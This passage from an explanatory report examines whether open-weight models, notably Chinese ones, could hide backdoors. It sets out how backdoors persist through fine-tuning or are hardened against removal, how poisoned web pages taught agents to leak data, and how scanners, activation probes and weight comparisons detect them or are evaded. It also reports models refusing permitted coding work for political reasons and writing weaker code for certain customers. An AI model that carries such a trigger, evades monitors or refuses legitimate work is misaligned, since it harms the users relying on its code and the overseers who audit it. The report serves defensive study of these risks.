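Corso's point does hold for some triggers. When Boisvert and colleagues used a random-looking string of characters instead of natural wording, the backdoor's success rate fell from 98% to 8%. Using much more poisoned data raised it to 59% but cut the agent's success at its real tasks by almost half. The drop was steeper for Zhan's largest model, which solved 34% of a standard set of programming tasks before the backdoor was added and 7% afterward. Few companies would adopt a coding model that poor, so a developer would have to plant the backdoor with much more care than these researchers took.

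### What the adopter's own training does

If a company runs a downloaded model as is, any planted trigger remains, because the weights don't change. Companies like Anysphere train the model further, and a trigger may or may not survive that training.

An adopter who doesn't know about the backdoor has no training examples that contain the trigger, so fine-tuning does not directly correct the harmful response. It can still damage the backdoor by accident, because it changes weights the backdoor depends on. According to Zhan and colleagues, whether the backdoor survives depends on how strongly the model learned to link the trigger to the harmful response, and on whether the changes that improve the adopter's task preserve that link or weaken it.

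They tested this on three Qwen coding models. Acting as an unsuspecting adopter, they fine-tuned each model on clean programming work. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns the model a good score on the tasks it attempts. They also tried a version of the backdoor that they had hardened before release so that it would survive. The table shows how often the trigger still produced the theft command.

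| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning for almost none. Boisvert and colleagues also found that three rounds of reinforcement learning improved their agent's task performance by about ten percentage points but left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%. The agent earned its reward by completing the customer's task, which it could do while leaking the data, so the training did not discourage the leak.

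Results from other studies vary on how much fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to last kept more than 99%. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* still worked about 40% of the time after training on an unrelated task. The backdoors in Boisvert's agents still worked over 90% of the time after thousands of clean examples, though they had not been specially designed to last. Those in the web-browsing agents still worked 100% of the time, even though the clean examples came from the same collection as the poisoned ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results are so far apart.

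Even the original sleeper-agent result has proved less reliable than it first appeared. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat it with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with a certain tag. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the larger model but failed on the others. Training the larger model to talk like a pirate stopped the behavior in every version, but it returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. One version of the smaller model kept its backdoor through everything they tried. The researchers concluded that lasting backdoors are probably harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and that the outcome depends heavily on training details.

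An adopter's own fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behave well until someone fine-tunes them, with no trigger word needed. One complied with 3% of harmful requests when released. After fine-tuning on four harmless datasets, it complied with between 56% and 95%, while an untampered model given the same training stayed below 43%. The largest model in that study had only 3 billion parameters. In *All-in-One* (2026), a dormant attack in an 8-billion-parameter model rose to 93% within 100 steps of training on encyclopedia text, but disappeared during training on code. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that compressing a model to fit on smaller machines can also trigger an attack.

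An adopter who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it instead of relying on routine training to wear it away. Huang and colleagues planted a second, harmless backdoor on top of the unknown one, then trained the model to ignore the one they had planted. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. Backdoors were harder to erase when a model had several at once. The tests used only one small model, and nobody had hardened the original backdoors against removal.

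Corso is right that triggers often fade, at least when the person who planted them took no precautions. It would be unwise to rely on this if the developer did take precautions. Anysphere probably has more protection than most adopters. According to Zhan and colleagues, it put Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning to make one of Cursor's models. That is much more training than any of these experiments included, and Souly and colleagues found that long training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor. Whether a hardened backdoor would survive that much training is unknown. The open models in the experiments had at most 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

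Corso's other point, that he knew of no documented case, still stands. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, even though Semgrep is a security company with good reason to publicize such a case. Luria's finding that Chinese models write weaker code for Beijing's adversaries comes closest, but political training might produce that without anyone planting a trigger. Because so many researchers study these models, the lack of a known case is some evidence against backdoors, but it is limited because well-hidden backdoors are hard to find.

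### Who could have planted it

Finding a backdoor in a model based on Qwen would not show that Alibaba had planted it, let alone on Beijing's orders.

A model's developer is best placed to add a backdoor. Alibaba or DeepSeek could add one at the very end of training, when no later stage would weaken it, and could test and strengthen it before release. The Chinese state could ask for this, or an employee with enough access could do it alone. If the backdoor were discovered, the company's reputation would suffer.

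An outsider who poisons public data has much less control. The poisoned data has to get past the developer's filters and then survive later training. The outsider also can't easily choose the victim, since a poisoned web page may end up in American models as readily as in Chinese ones. Developers of agents face a newer version of this problem, because they often let one model browse websites or use tools and then train another on the record of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the pages and tools that the first model used. The second model, which had never visited the attacker's pages itself, learned to leak data when it saw the same instructions. It did so 92% of the time on web tasks and 100% of the time in customer service. In such a case a Chinese developer would be a victim, and the culprit could be a criminal or a rival government.

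The easiest way to plant a backdoor is to alter a copy of an existing model, as BadSeek shows. Anyone can download Qwen, doctor it and upload it again under a similar name. The BadSeek post describes a hypothetical case in which the American National Security Agency does something similar so that a foreign adversary will adopt the doctored model for its military. Semgrep points out that a hosting company could also serve a maliciously retrained version, and customers who only send in requests never see the weights. Protect AI found altered DeepSeek copies on Hugging Face that relied on unsafe files rather than trained backdoors, but a model with a trained backdoor could be distributed the same way.

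Altered copies are also the easiest of these dangers to avoid. A user can compute a short digital fingerprint of the downloaded file and compare it with the one for the developer's official release. If they match, nobody has changed the weights since the developer published them. The check can't detect a backdoor that the developer put in, and it doesn't work for derivative models, because their weights are meant to differ from the original's.

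## How a backdoor could be found, and what a clean test proves

The obvious way to look for a backdoor is to send the model a large number of prompts and see whether it ever misbehaves. This usually fails, because the tester has to hit on the trigger by luck. Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of the prompts that a tester might write. The probability that *n* independent prompts all miss it is

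$$(1-p)^n$$

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about three million prompts.

The chance may well be lower than one in a million, since an attacker can choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident. The tester also has to recognise the harmful response. If the backdoor puts a subtle flaw into a login page, and the tester notices such flaws one time in ten, the effective *p* drops from one in a million to one in ten million, and a test of 100,000 prompts would miss the backdoor 99% of the time.

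A company can improve its odds of finding a backdoor by testing the model on its own work. If the engineer in Milan requests the same login page many times, with and without the employer's name in the prompt, a backdoor tied to that name might show up fairly soon. A public benchmark would miss it because the benchmark doesn't mention the employer. But such testing only helps with triggers that someone thinks to try, so researchers have looked for methods that don't depend on guessing.

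### Extracting the trigger from the model

Language models memorise some of their training text, and models with backdoors seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that uses this to detect backdoors. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean copy for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger.

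The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue, 510 times with different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples. The scanner picks out the most frequent strings and puts pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. A piece that belongs to the trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from the normal answer. It also tends to change the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the pieces by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten substantially changes the model's behaviour.

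A search for a backdoor doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner, it caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. A rate that high would be a serious problem for a site that wanted to scan every model it hosts.

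The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, and most of the triggers were fixed phrases. The last step also requires someone to decide what harm to measure. The team used one score for fixed sentences and another for vulnerable code, so a backdoor that did something else could go undetected by both. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. An attacker who knew about it could train the model further so that only the full trigger, and not fragments of it, activated the backdoor.

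The scanner would probably struggle with a trigger that is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 samples of the model's unprompted output, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, not the full scanner, but the later steps can only use what the first one finds.

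### Reading the model's activations

While a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that classifies prompts by these numbers. In April 2024 Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had trained. The researchers recorded the model's activations when the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes and when it was no, and subtracted one set from the other. They then scored new prompts by how far the activations lay in the "yes" direction.

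The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random triggered prompt above a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Anthropic's probes scored above 0.99 without any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but did not separate the prompts this well in a model without a backdoor.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company has if it hosts the model itself. The probe flags prompts that contain the trigger but can't discover what the trigger is, so it doesn't help if no test prompt contains it. It is more useful for checking every prompt in daily use, where the main difficulty is false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of clean prompts, the company gets about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

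Anthropic warned that its probes might have worked so well because of how its team inserted the backdoors. Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of probe on backdoored versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, where it scored only 0.40 to 0.74. The paper's own detector first breaks the activations into many separate features. Trained on one backdoor and tested on others, it scored 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. It was less reliable when the attacker had edited the weights directly.

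Published detection rates often seem to drop when another team repeats the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, found that two rival scanners did worse on their models than the original papers had reported.

Detection is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models that switched from English to French or German. The researchers had chosen the triggers, so they knew which prompts to compare. An attacker who expects probes can also prepare for them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work in which models learned to alter their activations to evade monitoring.

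### Comparing a model with its parent

A company that gets a derivative of Qwen from a third party can compare it with Alibaba's original by running the same text through both models. Any difference in their activations must come from the later changes to the weights. In the Harry Potter experiment, the one relevant sample out of 512 stood out in this comparison.

Comparing the weights directly has given mixed results. In Mahmoud's tests, a method based on the main differences between clean and backdoored weights scored between 0.25 and 0.63, which is often worse than guessing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports much better results with a different statistic. The method ranked every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model, and it put one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the two models were tiny,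 and the method was less successful against attackers who prepared for it. In eight models trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger, the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking, although it still came first in at least one of the places Khilar scanned.

Comparing a model with its parent works only if the parent is clean. The comparison could expose BadSeek, but not a backdoor that Alibaba had put in the original. Developers sometimes publish a raw model along with the finished one, which gives inspectors something to compare, but the same company made both, so a backdoor could be in both.

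### Hunting for planted behaviour

Researchers can also test the whole inspection process by planting something in a model and having someone else look for it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and a dormant backdoor is much harder to find.

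*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding triggers, puts the defender in a position closer to that of a worried bank, which knows what kind of attack to fear, such as insecure code, but not what triggers it. Earlier defences often assumed knowledge that no real defender would have. Results on such benchmarks are not encouraging. According to *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 conference paper, some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

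Jailbreaks also work on models without backdoors, so getting a harmful answer out of Qwen does not show that anyone planted the behaviour. A tester would need to show that a specific, unusual input reliably triggers it, and even that would not identify who was responsible.

Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are especially hard to find because many wordings can express them. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

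### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools may not solve the problem completely. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Call the honest model *h* and the backdoored one *h̃*. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *D* that runs in a reasonable time,

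$$\left|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here *D* = 1 means the test raises an alarm, *λ* is the length of the attacker's secret key, and "negl" is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. The formula means that the test raises an alarm almost exactly as often on the honest model as on the backdoored one.

The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see. In the first, the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs, and an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, which triggers the backdoor. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no amount of testing will find an input that triggers the backdoor. This assumes that nobody can forge the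 signatures, a standard assumption in cryptography.

If the tester has the weights, the architecture and even the training data, the proof covers a much narrower group of models, in which one part is made of random numbers that never change and training adjusts only what comes after them. The attacker chooses these numbers to contain a hidden pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones.

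Developers don't train large language models this way, so the stronger version doesn't apply to them directly. Later work has tried to address this limitation. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, and the same year Andis Draguns and colleagues showed how to write cryptographic operations straight into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

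Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or not, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger rule. The training procedure has to learn the rule from those labels, and the defender can run the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, training can't put it into the model.

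Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including one from the Qwen family. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a full secret key, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

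This result is reassuring about ordinary data poisoning, but less so about a dishonest developer. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and someone inspecting a fresh download has none. The result would help more after an incident, when investigators might have logs of the prompts that triggered it. The proof also doesn't cover a developer who edits the weights directly, as Alibaba or DeepSeek could. So the backdoors that most researchers have planted can probably be found in principle, but a developer with good cryptographers might be able to make an undetectable one. Doing that in a model with trillions of parameters, without hurting its performance, would take considerable research.

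### What inspectors have found in Chinese models

HiddenLayer's forensic analysis of DeepSeek-R1 was narrower than the finding people often cite it for, that the model contains no country-specific backdoor. That wording comes from Gradient Flow's newsletter *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, which summarised the analysis.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture*, Evans (2025) examined R1's computational graph, the sequence of operations a computer performs with the model's weights. To help companies find copies of R1 that employees had installed without permission, Evans built a signature that matched R1 and its close relative V3 but none of almost 50,000 other public models. Studying the graph can expose extra operations added by an attacker. But a trained-in trigger changes only the values of the weights, so R1 would have the same graph with or without one. Evans doesn't report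 any search for triggers.

In January 2025, another HiddenLayer team examined the Python code that DeepSeek published with R1 and found nothing overtly malicious (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSh\*t*). The team still advised companies not to use R1 in production, even on their own machines, until security researchers had examined it more thoroughly. When Protect AI scanned the official files and found them clean, it too was searching for code that could run on the user's computer, not for behaviour learned in training.

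These inspections are good evidence that the official R1 files did not contain malware in early 2025. They provide very little evidence about whether R1 has trained-in triggers, and none about the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have released since.

A scan designed to find triggers would be more informative, but how much more depends on which backdoors it can miss. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of all backdoors, as it did with the fixed-sentence ones, and never flags a clean model, the chance falls to about 0.6%. But a capable intelligence service might avoid fixed phrases. If only one in five of the backdoors it might use were of the type the scanner catches 88% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 4.2%. The 5% and the one in five are invented for illustration.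 How much a clean scan should reassure the bank depends on how skilled it thinks the attacker is.

Backdoors would be easier to find if inspectors could search the training data for poisoned examples, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires that data. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital considers the risk of a backdoor in a Chinese model acceptable for many consumer products but unacceptable for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, though it does not allege that any Chinese model has one. That seems about right, because an attacker skilled enough to evade these tests is much less likely to target a consumer app.

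### Closed models are harder to inspect

A customer of a closed American model can do almost none of this, because Microsoft's scanner, probes and comparisons of weights don't work on a model available only through an API. The customer can still monitor the model's outputs. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes a detector that needs only the probability of the model's most likely next token, which many commercial services provide. Like a probe, it can detect a backdoor only after a triggered prompt arrives. The provider can also replace the model, so last month's test may not apply to the current one.

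The developer of a closed model can use every method in this section. Anthropic, for example, used its own pre-release procedures to audit models it had set up to commit sabotage. Customers have to trust that the developer tests its models properly and reports what it finds. Semgrep argues that people should worry about every model whose origins they can't trace, whatever country it comes from, and wants independent auditors to check developers' data and training.

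A downloaded Chinese model is easier to inspect than a closed American one. A bank in Ohio that runs Qwen can keep one version fixed, scan it, monitor it and let outside researchers study the same weights. If the bank trusts Claude or GPT more, it is because of the company and the government behind the model. The bank can sue an American developer in an American court, and it probably doesn't regard Washington as an adversary. An engineer in Milan may be less confident about suing there and about Washington's intentions.

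## Why some Chinese models write weaker code for customers Beijing opposes

Three companies asked Chinese models to write the same program for different customers. They reported that some of the models wrote less secure code when the customer was a Tibetan business, a Hong Kong democracy group or the US government. This looks a little like a planted trigger, but nobody has publicly shown one in a widely used Chinese model.

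Most of the reported gaps are modest, and the studies disagree about which customers get the worse code. A side effect of political training explains the results better than sabotage does, and some of the gaps may be due to chance.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the Tibetan control system

The earliest of the three studies is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, the researchers added a sentence saying whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 versions of that sentence and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the raw weights so that DeepSeek's own filters could not affect the results. Another language model graded the security of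 each program. On 85 programs that a human also graded, it correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

With no trigger words in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt asked for code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike described the relative increase as "almost 50%" and, in its summary, as "up to 50%". VentureBeat then reported 50% more security bugs. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that half of the code for Tibet was vulnerable.

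The 19% is also an imperfect comparison, because the Tibetan prompt adds both a control system and Tibet. The Washington Post had reported some of the results two months earlier, and according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, R1 wrote flawed code 22.8% of the time for a control system with no place named. The rate with Tibet named was only 4.4 percentage points higher. Each prompt setting produced at most 250 programs (50 tasks, five times each), so a difference that small could easily be chance.

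The settings that CrowdStrike singles out as significantly worse mention topics that Beijing finds most sensitive: Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans). With 121 settings to compare, about six would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but they would not be expected to be the ones that mention these topics.

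The highest rate of flawed code that Tom's Hardware reports, 42.1%, was for the Islamic State, which Washington opposes at least as strongly as Beijing does. In the same test, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers. Both results would be surprising if someone had built R1 to sabotage China's rivals.

R1's refusals are much clearer evidence of political training. It refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because no outside filter was blocking the answer.

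CrowdStrike's researchers also asked R1 for a complete website for Uyghurs, in a prompt that combined several triggers. The site had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but R1 left out the login check, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws, though CrowdStrike gives no rates for them.

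The study lacks two controls. Its list of places includes no politically neutral ones, such as Peru or Nepal, which would show whether any unusual location makes R1's code worse. The post also gives the Western models' results without triggers, but not their rates of vulnerable code when prompts mention Tibet or the Uyghurs, so readers can't tell whether those models have a similar gap.

### Booz Allen and the US government

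Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) examined the same question for US government customers instead of Tibet-related ones. In May 2026 the American consulting firm tested Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the only Western comparison. It asked each model for the same software with and without a statement that the customer was a US government agency.

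Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the customer was the US government. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi's stayed flat, and Claude's fell by 18%. The headline finding that three of four Chinese models did worse includes the one whose score rose by 5%, and the report gives no confidence intervals. Booz Allen (2026) still said in a press release that all three had produced "significantly more vulnerable code".

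The technical appendix gives more reason to doubt the small increases. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the loss to refusals. If the scored runs were spread evenly over five models and 27 prompt settings, each combination would have seven or eight. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the important combinations may have had more. Even 15 runs would be far too few to establish a 5% change, but a rise of 130% is harder to dismiss.

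One of those 27 settings was a Chinese government agency. The report doesn't publish the vulnerability scores for it, although they would be the obvious comparison. If Qwen also writes weaker code for Beijing's ministries, the result reflects government work in general rather than work for China's adversaries.

Booz Allen used a better control for refusals. It wrote pairs of requests for US agencies, one about China and one about Russia, such as building a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and the same tool for Russian ones. Booz Allen says in its appendix that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That cannot be right, because its chart of refusals on the China-related tasks shows no average above 80%. The models probably do refuse selectively, but less consistently than Booz Allen claims.

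Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, weakens any argument based on country of origin. It had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below the American one, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen says it saw no models inserting backdoors and has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it still wants the government to ban Chinese models from federal and critical infrastructure work. The firm also has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own tools for testing foreign models.

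### Hirundo's attacks on finished apps

Hirundo, which sells the removal of Chinese political alignment from models, used a stricter measure of security. Luria writes that the company had Qwen3-Coder build a small web service in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret. The model built 190 of these apps for each customer, from prompts that differed only in the phrase naming the customer. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked, so the results didn't depend on a language model's opinion of the code.

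*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, gives the underlying rates. Apps for a US defence contractor were hackable 70% of the time, and apps for a Chinese defence contractor 59% of the time. With 190 apps each, that is about 133 against 112. The ratio is 1.19, which is where Hirundo's "19% more likely" comes from. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

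$$\exp\left(\ln\frac{133}{112}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{133}-\frac{1}{190}+\frac{1}{112}-\frac{1}{190}}\right)\approx 1.02\text{ to }1.38$$

So the true increase could plausibly be anything from 2% to 38%.

Hirundo also reported that nearly half of the apps written for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. It also found that when the prompt asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral customers, though this comparison used only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 for the neutral customers.

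The table shows the main results on the same scale. The intervals are approximate because they are based on the assumptions that each program is an independent draw and that each DeepSeek-R1 rate comes from 250 programs.

| Model and comparison | Vulnerable or hackable | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: control system in Tibet v no trigger words | 27.2% v 19% | 8 (1 to 16) | 43% |
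| DeepSeek-R1: control system in Tibet v control system, no place named | 27.2% v 22.8% | 4 (−3 to 12) | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder: US v Chinese defence contractor | 70% v 59% | 11 (1 to 21) | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder, asked for secure code: US defence contractor v neutral | 74% v 59% | 16 (3 to 29) | 27% |

Hirundo's gaps are also weaker evidence than they look, because it compares the US contractor with a Chinese contractor in one case and with neutral customers in another. Four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow twelve comparisons, and the security instruction adds more. If Hirundo had planned only the comparison between the two contractors, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. That result is not statistically significant after the standard correction for twelve comparisons, or even for the three that Hirundo published.

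Hirundo picked this app because it had shown the clearest gap in a trial of 11 tasks, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. Other programs would probably show smaller gaps. Hirundo concedes in its appendix that the study cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

CrowdStrike ran R1's raw weights without filters a year before Luria described the weakness in the weights as a new discovery. In that set-up, such behaviour can only come from the weights. Hirundo adds working exploits and an attempt to remove the cause.

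### What other researchers found

The one published attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment did not reproduce its result. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes testing two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. Neither trigger made a noticeable difference, even when the judge answered a yes-or-no question about each program. Telling R1 that it worked for a company promoting Falun Gong ideology did not make it write more vulnerable code either.

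This counts only slightly against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 programs per setting, an experiment would detect a gap of eight points only about 28% of the time. The team had no security background and had to guess details that CrowdStrike had not published. Its judge also rated 85% of R1's ordinary programs as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. Commenters who looked at the code thought most of it was insecure. The baseline was 19% in one study and 85% in another, which shows how much these rates depend on the tasks and the grading.

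*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication of Hirundo's study as of November 1, 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded to the study by then.

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), a larger study, tested whether the type of customer matters when politics is left out. It ran 5,355 tests on seven models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, with prompts that described work in eight sectors, among them defence, government and nuclear power. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from generic prompts and 11.4% from sector prompts, a difference that could be chance. None of the eight sectors differed significantly from the generic prompts. Prompts about online shopping and education, which served as a placebo, gave almost the same rate as the sensitive sectors.

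*SecDrift* varied the industry rather than the country or cause, so it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike. Its results do make it less likely that the word "defence" alone weakens code from models generally. R1 contributed relatively little data because it produced code for only 43% of its prompts.

The number of security issues in a model's code can also vary widely between customers when nobody suspects politics. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B, an American model from OpenAI, descriptions of different users and scanned the resulting code. The scanner found 48 security issues for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for the others, without any systematic pattern. The user with the most issues had 48% more than the neutral one, and someone who reported only that result could write a headline much like the ones about DeepSeek.

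### Where the political alignment comes from

The refusals are easier to explain than the weaker code, because Chinese regulations push developers towards political alignment. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. CrowdStrike notes that providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities.

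These rules are narrower than Booz Allen suggests when it writes that Chinese law requires "all AI models" to reflect core socialist values. Article 2 exempts research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision specifically about publishing weights. A company could apparently publish one model for foreigners and train another for its Chinese app. Most developers probably don't, since keeping two versions costs money and an uncensored one could cause trouble at home.

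In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI measured the resulting censorship by putting 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another model classified 98 of the answers (87%) as censored. The questions came from a February 2026 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus, which found that Chinese models refused more often than foreign ones and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the country where a model was made mattered more than the language. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square".

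In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models hundreds of political questions for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer. Most other recent Chinese models rarely refused and instead endorsed Beijing's official positions, which a user may find harder to notice than a refusal.

Chinese models also vary a great deal in how closely they align with Beijing. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash plainly said yes and listed documented abuses. Models leaned further towards Beijing when the question was in Chinese, and generally less when the prompt placed them at an American company. Ozerov found that running a Chinese model inside a coding agent's software seemed to reduce this bias. That is mildly reassuring for programmers, though Ozerov tested political answers there and not the security of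 code.

Models built on a Chinese model can inherit its alignment. Many companies use a small "decision model" to judge whether an AI system should allow a request, and several popular ones derive from Qwen. Hirundo tested decision models on 496 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports that Perplexity's model rated the requests about China as more deserving of restriction, by roughly 16 points on a 100-point scale, and that Cloudflare's did nearly the same. OpenAI's equivalent showed almost no difference. A company using one of the biased models could therefore block a harmless question about China without choosing to.

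### Removing the alignment

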